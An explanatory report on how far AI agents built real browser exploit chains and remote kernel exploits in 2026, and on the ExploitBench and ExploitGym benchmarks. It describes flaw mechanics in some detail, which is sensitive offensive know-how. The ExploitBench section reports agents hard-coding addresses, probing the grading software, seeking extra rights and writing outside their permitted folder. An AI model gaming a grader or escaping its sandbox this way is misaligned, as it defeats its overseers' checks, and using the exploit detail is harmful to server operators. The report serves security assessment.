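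Outsiders could not check the browser results at the time. No vendor had patched the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the browsers' names and all technical detail. They gave no time or cost for the browser work, though they say of the model's exploits in general that some took it hours and would have taken expert testers weeks. In place of evidence, they published cryptographic hashes of two browser exploits and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting the flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly produce a different document with the same string. Once Anthropic releases an exploit, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April, but not that it works.

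### XBOW's Chrome chain, August 2026

XBOW's chain is much better confirmed, because Google examined the flaws and paid for the result. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News, reports that the company set itself the challenge in January 2026. Its first complete Chrome chain took two months, and the one that won Google's reward took six days, from 2 to 7 August.

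XBOW attacked Chrome Beta, the test version that Google publishes before each main release, running on Windows. It used the signed build that Google ships. The victim only had to load a web page for the Calculator program to open. Researchers usually demonstrate attacks with Calculator because it is harmless, but an attacker who can start it from a web page could also start other programs.

The chain used three flaws:

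- A flaw in V8 let the page read and write throughout the V8 sandbox.
- A flaw in Chrome's image-decoding code got past the V8 sandbox, though only far enough to make a single write of the attacker's choosing in the memory beyond it.
- A flaw in Chrome's crash handler, a program that runs without a sandbox and inspects processes that have failed, got past the renderer sandbox and let the attacker's code run on the computer.

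The escape from the V8 sandbox resembles the errors that V8's developers described in 2024, in which code outside the sandbox trusts something inside it. Dolan-Gavitt explains that Chrome's image-decoding code relied on a property that the V8 sandbox deliberately does not enforce. The agents found and exploited this mistake rather than breaking the sandbox's design, much as the agents in Heelan's QuickJS experiment got through gaps in how real systems apply their defences.

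XBOW divided the work rather than asking one agent for a complete exploit. It ran parallel searches for flaws in general, memory corruption in V8, an escape from the V8 sandbox and an escape from the renderer sandbox, with a further effort to integrate the parts. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. They searched Chrome's source code, tested hypotheses, built proofs of concept and developed the stages of the exploit. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. The Hacker News reports that Dolan-Gavitt was the only researcher working with the agents on the awarded chain.

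XBOW took the layers one at a time, which is when Ptacek's premise about layered defences works best. But a person divided the work and judged when a part was good enough to use. XBOW's result therefore supports the claim that agents can get through each layer more than the claim that they can plan the whole chain without help.

The division also helped when one version of the chain relied on a flaw that Google turned out to know about already, which could have disqualified the entry. XBOW had prepared alternatives and given each stage a fixed way of handing over to the next, so it replaced that part without rebuilding the rest. A vendor can normally break a chain by fixing any one of its flaws. An attacker with alternatives ready loses much less from each fix, and agents make it easier to look for them.

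#### What the six days cost

Dolan-Gavitt estimates from the agents' logs that the six-day run cost roughly $40,000 in fees for using the model through its API. This excludes his own time and the months of work before August. The figure is also for an attempt that succeeded. Carlini and colleagues warn about their own figures that the cost of a successful run makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which run will succeed, and the same caution applies to a campaign. Google's $250,000 reward was still more than six times the API fees.

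Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a human team of four would take six to nine months. XBOW's first submission took two months, making it three to four and a half times as fast in calendar time, and the awarded chain was about ten times as fast as that first submission.

Part of that tenfold gain must come from practice. By August, XBOW had been working on Chrome since January, had already completed one chain, and had learned how to run such a campaign. Two months is probably the fairer figure for a skilled group new to the task. The gap looks far larger in labour than in calendar time, because four people working for six to nine months put in some 500 to 750 working days, against six for Dolan-Gavitt. But that ratio of about 100 to one counts the human team's whole effort and only the last week of XBOW's.

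#### How Google confirmed it

Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws. Its release notes credit Dolan-Gavitt with two of them, both rated high severity: the crash-handler flaw, fixed on 25 August, and the V8 flaw, fixed on 3 September. Google fixed the image-decoding flaw in the same release cycle, but The Hacker News could not confirm a public identifier for it because the number in XBOW's announcement belongs to the V8 flaw. This gap matters little, since Google paid for the chain as a whole.

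Google's payment to XBOW was the first $250,000 reward for a full Chrome chain under rules introduced in April 2026. In 2025, Google had paid the same amount to a researcher known as Micky for escaping Chrome's sandbox, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported. Micky's demonstration also opened Calculator, and it worked 70 to 80% of the time. The payment to XBOW is therefore good evidence that its chain was real, but a poor measure of how the chain compares with the best work of human specialists.

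### Anthropic's Chrome and Safari chains, October 2026

On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* presented five attack chains that the company had built over the previous few months with an unreleased research model. Two attacked browsers, and the others attacked locked Android phones, Windows servers and Linux servers.

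The Chrome chain ran on a stock Mac. Anthropic calls it a one-click attack because the victim only has to open the malicious page. Calculator started within seconds of the page loading, according to *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026).

The model used four flaws in turn. The first let the page corrupt memory inside V8. The second got past the V8 sandbox and gave the attacker control of the renderer. The third, in the way Chrome stores website data, revealed the memory layout of the browser process, which address randomisation is supposed to hide. Knowing that layout, the model used the fourth flaw, in a sign-in feature, to run code outside the renderer sandbox.

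XBOW's chain and this one crossed the same two sandboxes, but on different operating systems and through different parts of the browser. Both meet the definition of a full chain. According to The Hacker News, the Mac chain ends with code running outside the browser's sandbox, so it gives the attacker less access than the April chain, which reached the kernel.

The Safari chain instead let a malicious site read data from other sites where the visitor was signed in, such as an email account or a bank. The victim only had to visit the page. The exploit crossed the barrier between websites, as one of Mythos Preview's results had done in April, but it was not a full chain because it did not run the attacker's code on the device outside the browser. It is still a serious browser exploit, since an attacker who only wants to read someone's email would need nothing more.

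#### What the vendors' credits establish

Apple fixed the Safari flaws in iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2 on 29 June, four months before Anthropic described the attack. Google finished fixing the flaws in the Chrome chain with Chrome 156 on 20 October. Anthropic says it had by then reported 62 Chrome flaws that received public identifiers and fixes, all rated high or critical. Thirteen of these were sandbox escapes, and a chain needs only one to get past the sandbox, the hardest barrier for a malicious page.

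Google credits some, but not all, of the 62 fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". Apple also credits Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. These public credits are independent evidence that the flaws existed and that Anthropic reported them. They are weaker evidence that the four Chrome flaws worked together as one attack. The Hacker News points out that readers depend on Anthropic's own account for that. Google, by contrast, paid XBOW specifically for a full chain.

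The credits also show little about who did the work, because they record who reported a flaw, and a person normally does that however it was found. In crediting Anthropic, Google describes a person with an AI assistant. For the flaws XBOW found, Google names Dolan-Gavitt, although agents had searched the code and developed the stages.

#### What Anthropic leaves open

Anthropic says the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News notes that the company does not name the model or give a step-by-step account of what people did. "Initial prompting" could mean that someone asked once for a Chrome exploit, and the model then found four suitable flaws and joined them. It could equally mean that a researcher prompted the model again for each stage and passed along the result of the previous one. In that case, the researcher would have planned the chain, even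 if the model wrote all the code.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's model or a researcher chose these four flaws, out of 62, as ones that would work together. In XBOW's August project, researchers made that choice. If a researcher also made it at Anthropic, the two projects were more alike than Anthropic's description suggests.

Anthropic also writes in its introduction that the attacks needed "little to no user interaction". The user here is the victim, so the phrase should not be read as a description of how much help the model had in the laboratory.

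Anthropic claims that one model found several separate flaws and combined them into a working exploit, which only a few specialist teams had done before. The flaws and their fixes make it credible that the model found them. A record of the prompts, the failed attempts and the points where a person stepped in would make it easier to judge whether the model also combined them into an exploit.

### How far the agents worked alone

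The table sets the cases side by side. The two Mythos Preview chains may be the same one.

| Case | Flaws | Barriers crossed | Time and AI cost | What people did | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, primitives in several unnamed browsers (April) | Not stated | Defences inside the browser's engine | Not stated | Made the initial request | Company's account |
| Mythos Preview, four-flaw chain in an unnamed browser (April) | Four | Renderer and operating-system sandboxes | Not stated | Nothing after the initial request, by one passage | Company's account |
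| Mythos Preview, web page to kernel (April) | Not stated | Renderer sandbox, then the kernel's protection | Not stated | Worked with the model to extend its exploit | Company's account and a hash |
| XBOW, Chrome Beta on Windows (August) | Three | V8 sandbox, renderer sandbox | Six days, about $40,000 | Chose targets, gave context, redirected searches, picked the parts to join | Google's fixes, credits and reward |
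| Anthropic's unreleased model, Chrome on macOS (October) | Four | V8 sandbox, address randomisation, renderer sandbox | Part of a few months' work on five chains | "Initial prompting", with no breakdown | Google's fixes and credits; company's account of the chain |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, Safari (October) | Several | Separation between websites | Part of the same work | "Initial prompting", with no breakdown | Apple's fixes and credits; company's account of the chain |

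Agents now find browser flaws almost entirely by themselves. The evidence is stronger for this job than for the other three. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, it said the model had found nearly all of its thousands of zero-days on its own. Automatic tools can detect most memory errors, so false reports are rare. Carlini's team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

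People still do much of the checking. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic reports that its models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. This backlog delays a company that wants to send maintainers accurate reports, but it would delay an attacker much less, because an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works and ignore the other candidates.

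Agents also do most of the work of building primitives, though they became good at it only recently. Opus 4.6 almost never turned a flaw into a working exploit. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also built primitives in real browsers without help. XBOW's agents developed the individual stages of its chain, but a researcher challenged their results, so the chain does not show how they would have done unsupervised. The evidence, which comes mainly from one company, suggests that agents can build primitives alone in at least some current browsers.

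The evidence conflicts on whether agents can join the stages of a chain on their own. XBOW's chain is the best documented, and a person decided how its parts would fit together. Anthropic's October chain has the strongest recent claim of autonomy, but its human share is the least well documented. The difference may reflect a better model, a less precise description, or both.

XBOW's experience also doesn't prove that agents needed the help. The company wanted a winning chain quickly and had an expert at hand, so it had no reason to test what the agents could do without him. His work is therefore only an upper limit on how much help the agents needed. Agents can do much of the work of joining exploits, since some of XBOW's agents worked on integration and Mythos Preview combined up to four Linux flaws by itself. Anthropic's account makes it likely that its newest model can join a whole browser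 chain with little help, but no outsider has been able to confirm it.

People chose the targets in every case. Anyone can name Chrome as a target, but deciding which part of it to search and when to abandon an unproductive search takes experience, and XBOW left those decisions to Dolan-Gavitt. Agents have begun to make smaller choices of this kind. Mythos Preview ranked the files in a project by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and when researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. In both tasks, a person had already chosen the software to attack and defined success.

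## Have agents built remote exploits against network stacks?

An agent took control of a machine through its TCP/IP code in one publicly described case. In October 2026 Anthropic presented an exploit, written by an unreleased model, that lets an attacker run commands as root on certain Linux servers just by sending them packets. Linux's developers have confirmed and fixed the flaw, but only Anthropic has provided evidence that the exploit works.

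The other attacks match only part of the forecast. Two could crash a machine but not take control of it, and one gained full control through a file-sharing service instead of the TCP/IP code.

| System and month of publication | Where the flaw lay | Result | What the target must be running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, April | TCP code | Repeatable crash | Anything that answers over TCP |
| FreeBSD, April | NFS file-sharing service, inside the kernel | Full control | The NFS server |
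| Linux, April | Several flaws in the kernel | No working remote exploit | Not stated |
| Linux, October | TCP code | Full control | A program that accepts multipath TCP connections |
| Windows, October | Handling of HTTP/3 web traffic | Repeatable crash | A server that answers HTTP/3 requests |

### OpenBSD: one number, two contradictory checks

TCP's byte numbers are 32 bits long and eventually wrap round to zero. A kernel can't tell which of two bytes came first by asking which number is larger, because byte 5 may well follow byte four billion. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD subtracted one number from the other and looked at the sign of the result. Under this rule, byte *a* counts as earlier than byte *b* when

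(*a* − *b*) mod 2³² ≥ 2³¹.

The rule gives the right answer as long as the two numbers are within 2³¹ of each other, which they always are in a genuine connection.

A twelve-hour clock shows how it fails when they don't. On this clock, one hour counts as earlier than another if the shorter way to it from the other is backwards. So 7 is earlier than 12, because it is five hours back from 12, and later than 2, because it is five hours forward from 2. That is a contradiction, because 12 is two hours back from 2 and therefore earlier than 2, so anything earlier than 12 should also be earlier than 2.

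OpenBSD's kernel compared numbers this way when it updated its list of gaps, the stretches of data that the other machine had not yet acknowledged. If a newly acknowledged range covered a gap, the kernel deleted that gap. If the range began beyond everything acknowledged so far, the kernel added a new gap at the end of the list. When the list held a single gap, a range could trigger both actions only if it began no later than that gap and beyond the highest acknowledged byte. No real position in the stream meets both conditions, but the kernel checked only that the end of the range was plausible, not the start. An attacker could therefore choose a start so far away that, like 7 on the clock, it met both conditions.

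The flaw came from the combination of the missing check and the comparison rule. Each was usually harmless by itself, which may help explain why the flaw survived for 27 years.

When both actions ran, the kernel deleted the only entry in the list and then tried to attach a new one. With no entry left to attach it to, the kernel wrote through a pointer that held zero. Operating systems normally keep address zero unused so that such a mistake halts the program, and when that program is the kernel, the whole machine crashes. The attacker can't choose another address, so can't build a primitive from this bug.

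Carlini and colleagues ran their agent on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The other runs produced several dozen further findings, none of them as serious. The agent therefore found a way to crash OpenBSD over the network but no way to control it. This is some evidence of OpenBSD's security, although it reflects one model and a budget that many attackers could exceed.

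Brumley and colleagues' 2008 attack on the Windows TCP/IP driver needed Microsoft's patch as a starting point, whereas Mythos Preview worked from code with a flaw that nobody had reported.

### FreeBSD: control through a file-sharing service

Mythos Preview spent several hours going through hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel, then wrote an exploit that gave root access. FreeBSD's code for authenticating NFS clients copied data from the client's packet into a stack buffer that was too small for it, so anyone who could reach the server could overwrite the return address without logging in. The flaw had been in FreeBSD for 17 years.

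The two mitigations missing on this path were stack canaries and KASLR. FreeBSD's developers had built the kernel with the weaker of two compiler settings, which adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. Without KASLR, the model could locate the pieces of existing code that it rearranged for the attack.

The remaining obstacles were the kind Ptacek compares to jigsaw puzzles. The server rejected any request without an identifier derived from details of that machine, and an attacker guessing blindly would have had about four billion possibilities to try. The model noticed that servers offering a newer version of NFS reveal enough about themselves before login to reduce this to a few guesses. A single request was also too short to hold the whole attack, so the model split it across several.

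#### The dispute over what it proved

Critics thought Anthropic had greatly overstated this result. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, makes the fullest case. It describes the flaw as a textbook stack overflow on a target without modern defences, and points out that a current Linux kernel would have had both missing mitigations. Carlini and colleagues largely agree about the target. They call the flaw unusually exploitable and say the exploits they were free to discuss were the simplest they had.

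The critics also said that Claude had merely attacked a publicly known flaw. FreeBSD published its fix on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic presented the exploit. Three days after the fix, the security company Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for the flaw. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), the company made the request at 9:45 a.m. and had a working exploit by 5 p.m. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the person was away from the keyboard for much of the day. Claude wrote two exploits with different strategies, and both worked on the first try.

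The criticism is correct about Calif's exploit, since Calif began with the public advisory, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", so the flaw was public because Anthropic had reported it. The credit doesn't include which Claude model he used, and the blog flyingpenguin at first suspected the older Opus 4.6. Carlini then told the blog that Mythos Preview had found the flaw during internal testing, and the blog corrected its post.

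A subtler version of the objection is that Mythos Preview's training data included a fix for this bug, so the model was recalling it rather than discovering it. FreeBSD and MIT had both taken the code from the same source at the University of Michigan. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD imported an unfixed copy the following year. The model may have recognised the mistake from MIT's fix, but it would still have had to identify that FreeBSD's copy lacked it. Attackers also have no reason to care whether a finding is original. If the model did recall the fix, the case also fits Ptacek's first premise, that models already contain the field's published knowledge and can apply it wherever it is useful.

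The blog next argues that much cheaper models can do the same. The security company AISLE tested eight models with downloadable weights on the FreeBSD flaw, and all eight detected it, including a small one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. But AISLE gave the models the relevant pieces of code along with context and hints, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. Recognising a mistake in a short extract is far easier than finding it among hundreds of files. A model that detects a flaw also can't necessarily exploit it. flyingpenguin itself reports that one of the eight, Qwen3 32B, rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and then declared that there was no way to exploit it.

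The blog also reports that an outside researcher reproduced the OpenBSD flaw with Opus 4.6 in four prompts and found about fifteen more bugs in the TCP code. Someone repeating a published discovery knows roughly where to look, so the four prompts are weak evidence of how hard the flaw was to find originally. The fifteen other bugs would be better evidence that older models can search network code, but their value depends on how serious they are.

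There was also a disagreement about the word "autonomous". Carlini and colleagues had written that nobody took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request. In emails to the blog, Carlini said that he wrote the software that ran the search, prepared a FreeBSD system and started the agent. After the agent had found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe, he pointed the model at a second set-up for writing exploits. So he did act between the discovery and the exploit, but only to start the next stage, and he gave the model no technical help with finding or exploiting the flaw. But flyingpenguin overstates his role when it says that a person chose to aim the model at the faulty authentication code, because Carlini chose FreeBSD and the model found the file.

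Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.6 had exploited the same flaw for another company. They see the main difference between the models as human guidance, which Opus 4.6 required and Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic's account mentions the earlier exploit in a parenthesis, contrary to the blog's complaint that the company never mentioned it.

Calif's result is evidence that Mythos Preview was not the only model capable of such an attack. It also strengthens the general claim that agents can build remote exploits, because an outside company got a remote kernel exploit from an older model within a day. Calif did this on 29 March, the day before Ptacek published his forecast. The remaining objection is that the target was weakly defended, so neither exploit shows what an agent could do to a kernel with its defences in place.

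### Linux: from no exploit to root

Linux was harder to exploit remotely, and the model failed to do it in April, though finding flaws was not the obstacle. At a security conference in 2026, Carlini said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had found several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had never found one before, but "with these language models, I have a bunch."

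"Remotely exploitable" referred more to these flaws' potential than to exploits an agent had built. Mythos Preview failed to exploit any of the remote flaws it found in several thousand scans, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the kernel's layers of defence.

Six months later an unreleased model succeeded. *Claude findet Root-Lücke im Linux-Netzwerkstack* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the flaw to Linux kernel version 4.4, from 2015, and places it in the code that handles TCP over IPv4, the older version of the Internet Protocol. The IPv6 code does not have the flaw. An attacker can exploit it without logging in or getting anyone to click on anything. In Anthropic's demonstration, the exploit took 48 minutes to find an address in the kernel's memory and another five to open a command shell as root.

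#### What changed between April and October

Getting past KASLR was the hard part of the attack. It took about nine-tenths of the exploit's time, and the exploit gained control soon after.

A failed attempt to exploit this flaw also set the attacker back unusually little for a network attack. According to Cornelißen, it only prevents a connection from opening, and the machine keeps running, so the attacker can try again as often as necessary. The limit Heelan saw on agents, that one wrong step against a real target can end the attack, therefore hardly applied here. However, the attack takes most of an hour, and may take longer on a busy connection than in a laboratory, so the administrator of a well-monitored server might have time to notice it.

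The improvement since April therefore has two possible causes. The new model may be better at getting past the kernel's defences, or it may have found a flaw that was easier to exploit than those Mythos Preview found. Finding such a flaw is part of the skill, but the cause affects what to expect next. If the model is better at exploitation, it may now be able to exploit many of the flaws that Mythos Preview could only trigger in April. If the flaw was easier to exploit, the next remote exploit may have to wait for another like it. Testing Mythos Preview on the October flaw and the new model on the April flaws would show how much each cause contributed.

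#### Which servers the exploit reaches

The exploit works against servers running a program that accepts multipath TCP connections. Multipath TCP, an extension of TCP, lets one connection use several network routes at once, so a phone, for example, can move from Wi-Fi to a mobile network without interrupting a download. On Linux, a program has to turn it on when it opens a socket, the channel through which it receives connections.

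The programming language Go makes the exposure much wider. Since version 1.24, released in February 2025, Go's standard library has requested multipath TCP by default whenever a program listens for connections on Linux, even if the developer has never heard of the feature. Cornelißen observes that an ordinary web service written in Go is therefore the kind of target Anthropic described. OpenNET's *Удалённо эксплуатируемая уязвимость в TCP-стеке ядра Linux* (2026), a report from a Russian technology news site, gives the web server Caddy as an example.

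Many network services use Go, so the condition is common, but far from every Linux machine meets it. Programs built with older versions of Go don't turn on multipath TCP by default, and the exploit can't be used on a service that a firewall blocks the attacker from reaching. Administrators can also turn multipath TCP off for the whole system.

Turning off Multipath TCP (MPTCP) stops the exploit that Anthropic demonstrated but leaves the flaw in the kernel. Go's security team warned that the flaw is "not specific to MPTCP" and that machines without the extension might be open to a similar attack. OpenNET notes that nobody has yet demonstrated one. An exploit that didn't require MPTCP would be much closer to what people usually imagine as a remote exploit against a TCP/IP stack, because almost every Linux server on the internet would be a potential target.

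#### Crash or control

The flaw is well confirmed. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that the kernel's fix credits Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher, with reporting it. Neither the fix nor the flaw's public record mentions multipath TCP, and only Anthropic has connected the flaw to it. The company has not released the exploit's code, which is sensible while some distributions still lack a fix, but outsiders therefore can't test the claim of control.

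The severity scores show that experts disagreed about that claim. CVSS is a standard formula that turns answers about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. For a flaw that an attacker can use over the network without a login or any action by the victim, the formula typically gives:

- 9.8 if exploitation is easy and yields full control
- 8.1 if it yields full control but is difficult
- 5.9 if it is difficult and can only crash the machine

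The Linux kernel's security team rated the flaw's severity at 9.8. The Linux distributors Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE rated it between 5.9 and 8.1. Red Hat published both the 5.9 and the 8.1, one on its web page and the other in its advisory file. The lower score fits a flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine, and the higher score fits one that lets an attacker take control of it with difficulty.

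Red Hat argued that an attacker would need precise control over the kernel's memory to run code reliably, and that crashes were more likely. That is a reasonable judgement about a typical attacker, but a weaker argument against Anthropic's exploit, which Anthropic says gained that control within an hour. Anthropic's claim is credible because the flaw is real, the company has given specific timings, and Calif was able to reproduce control through the FreeBSD flaw in the company's earlier claim. Nobody outside Anthropic has yet reproduced control through the Linux flaw.

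As with the browser chains, Anthropic has published no record of what people did at each stage.

### Windows: a server that won't stay up

The Windows attack gives the attacker the least control of any of Anthropic's October results, but it would still harm its victims. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes an exploit that crashes a server over the network and keeps it down by repeating the attack. InternetUA's *Зламав Chrome, Windows і Android за секунди* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the attacker gains no access to the data on the server. A hospital or shop whose server never stays up may lose as much as one whose server has been broken into, but the attacker can't use the machine for anything else.

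Only servers that answer HTTP/3 requests are at risk. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, runs over a protocol called QUIC, which uses UDP, so the attack doesn't go through TCP. UDP is simpler than TCP and sends packets without first setting up a connection. It belongs to the same family of internet protocols, so someone using "TCP/IP stack" loosely might count this case, but the HTTP/3 requirement suggests a flaw in the handling of web traffic at a higher level.

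The evidence that an agent found this flaw is also thinner than for the others. FreeBSD and Linux credited Anthropic's researchers, but The Hacker News found no one credited in the public record of the Windows flaw. Microsoft patched it in April 2026, six months before Anthropic described the attack. Also in April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found ways to take down servers remotely by studying closed-source software, which they did not name. The Windows flaw could have come from that work, although Anthropic attributes its October exploits to the unreleased model.

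### How far this fulfils the forecast

The Linux exploit meets the technical part of Ptacek's forecast about TCP/IP stacks, even on a strict reading. It uses a flaw in the kernel's TCP code, works over the network without a login, and gives the attacker full control. The exploit came seven months after his essay.

The exploit still counts even though it depends on multipath TCP. Exploits commonly depend on some feature or setting, and the agent reached the kernel through the code that distinguishes the forecast from the FreeBSD case. The condition matters more for how many machines an attacker could reach than for whether an agent could build the exploit.

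Ptacek also pictured multiple exploits of this kind in the hands of teenagers. The public record contains only one case of an agent gaining control through TCP/IP code, by an unreleased model in its maker's laboratory, which is not enough to bear him out. The thousand runs on OpenBSD and the several thousand scans of Linux in April also show that success was far from routine for the best model of that time. However, agents have found remote crashes in the network code of two operating systems, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to knock machines offline.

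Two later Linux cases show that old flaws in network code were still being found at the end of the year. iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years* describes a flaw that lets a remote attacker take systems offline without logging in. Inside IT's *Linux-Lücke gefährdet Firewalls* (2026), published on 4 December, reports a flaw that lets specially prepared IPv6 packets get past firewall rules to services that should be blocked. Red Hat rated the second flaw's severity at 9.1, while Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, rated it at 6.1. That flaw doesn't crash a system or give an attacker control of it, but it could expose a service that the attacker then exploits by other means. These cases would be evidence about agents only if an agent had found the flaws, and even then neither would be a second example of control.

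## What do exploit benchmarks show?

The best AI models can now write working exploits for every flaw in one public benchmark and almost half of those in another. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in V8. In November, OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws in many kinds of software, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

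The known browser chains and network exploits are individual successes, and their makers published little about the attempts that failed. Benchmarks test every model on the same flaws, without expert help, and record failures as well as successes.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | – | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
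| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 26% |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's announcement. The security company FireCompass quotes the ExploitBench scores of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 from a table that Anthropic published.

The public ExploitBench leaderboard ranks models by the average share of the 16 abilities they demonstrate, according to the research group Epoch AI. A model can therefore score 34% while almost never achieving code execution. OpenAI does not define its measure, but a perfect score on any of the usual measures means code execution on all 41 flaws.

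ExploitGym scores depend heavily on test conditions. In the benchmark's own paper, GPT-5.5 solved 120 of the 898 tasks, or 13%. The 26% in the table is OpenAI's figure for the same model, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Comparisons are safer between models that one company tested in the same way, such as Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both worked without a time limit.

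### What a crash count misses

The first ExploitBench results, from May 2026, show that measuring only whether a model can cause a crash would be misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37, so Opus 4.7 would have scored about two-thirds as high on a test of triggering alone. But Mythos Preview also ran its own code through 18 of the flaws, while Opus 4.7 did not manage this with any.

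A crash count can also miss dangerous flaws. Lee and Brumley note that errors in V8's compilers rarely cause a crash, because the compiler silently produces wrong machine code that the usual detectors don't catch. *ExploitGym* describes one such flaw. The accompanying input crashed only a debugging version of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal one. GPT-5.4 still used the flaw to achieve code execution, though only with the main mitigations off. The flaw was reported after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised an exploit for it.

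Anthropic grades crashes by severity for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once at each of roughly 7,000 places where input enters about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the processor runs next. Opus 4.6 produced many crashes on the two lowest tiers, one on the third and none higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest tiers and a handful on the next two, and it reached the top tier on ten programs. Those ten programs were up to date, and the model had to find the flaws itself, which neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym requires.

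### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8

Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it runs on billions of devices and Google defends it unusually well. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw against the version in use, even if a fix already exists. The benchmark keeps V8's normal mitigations on, including the V8 sandbox. An agent receives the source code, the patch and a short description of the flaw it fixes, and has 300 turns.

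The benchmark places a random secret at an unpredictable address outside the V8 sandbox and requires the exploit to return it, since a program could otherwise print a false claim that it can read any memory. To demonstrate code execution, the exploit must perform an operation that JavaScript cannot, using a random value it receives only when the test starts. Each submission must pass three rounds with different memory layouts. This prevents an agent from succeeding with a hard-coded address, but it underrates exploits that work only some of the time.

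Lee and Brumley searched the records of 615 runs and found 429 submissions with addresses fixed in advance. In 19 other cases an agent tried to inspect the checking software or gain extra rights on the test machine, and twice an agent tried to write outside its permitted folder. None of these attempts earned credit.

#### Where the models stopped

The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given level in at least one of three runs. Lee and Brumley gave the models no encouragement or advice during these runs.

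| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Primitives inside the V8 sandbox | Primitives outside it | Redirected the processor | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
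| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three smaller or weaker models triggered some of the bugs but built no primitives.

Almost every model reached the faulty code, but this is weak evidence of skill because the patch shows where that code is. The V8 sandbox was the main obstacle. Five models each used ten or more flaws to corrupt memory inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it. In 18 of the 21 cases where it escaped, Mythos Preview completed the exploit by running its own code.

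In successful attempts, the model usually had its first primitives within about 40 turns and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. It spent most of the time on the last two steps. A run cost $204 on average, including failed runs. For the flaws it exploited, the model typically succeeded in two of its three runs.

Lee and Brumley also ran a version in which the software prompted agents to continue if they stopped early and to consolidate their results as the limit approached. In this version, Mythos Preview exploited 16 flaws to run its own code. Some were not among those it had exploited without the prompts, and Cheng and colleagues put the combined total at 21 of 41. The prompts helped GPT-5.5 build primitives on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with them, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

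GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the V8 sandbox on about half the flaws but got past the sandbox on only one or two. When it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, it exploited one flaw to execute its own code, in a run that cost $17.80. Cheng and colleagues count two such flaws on the public leaderboard. The security company Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, states that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox about half the time, but the paper does not support that.

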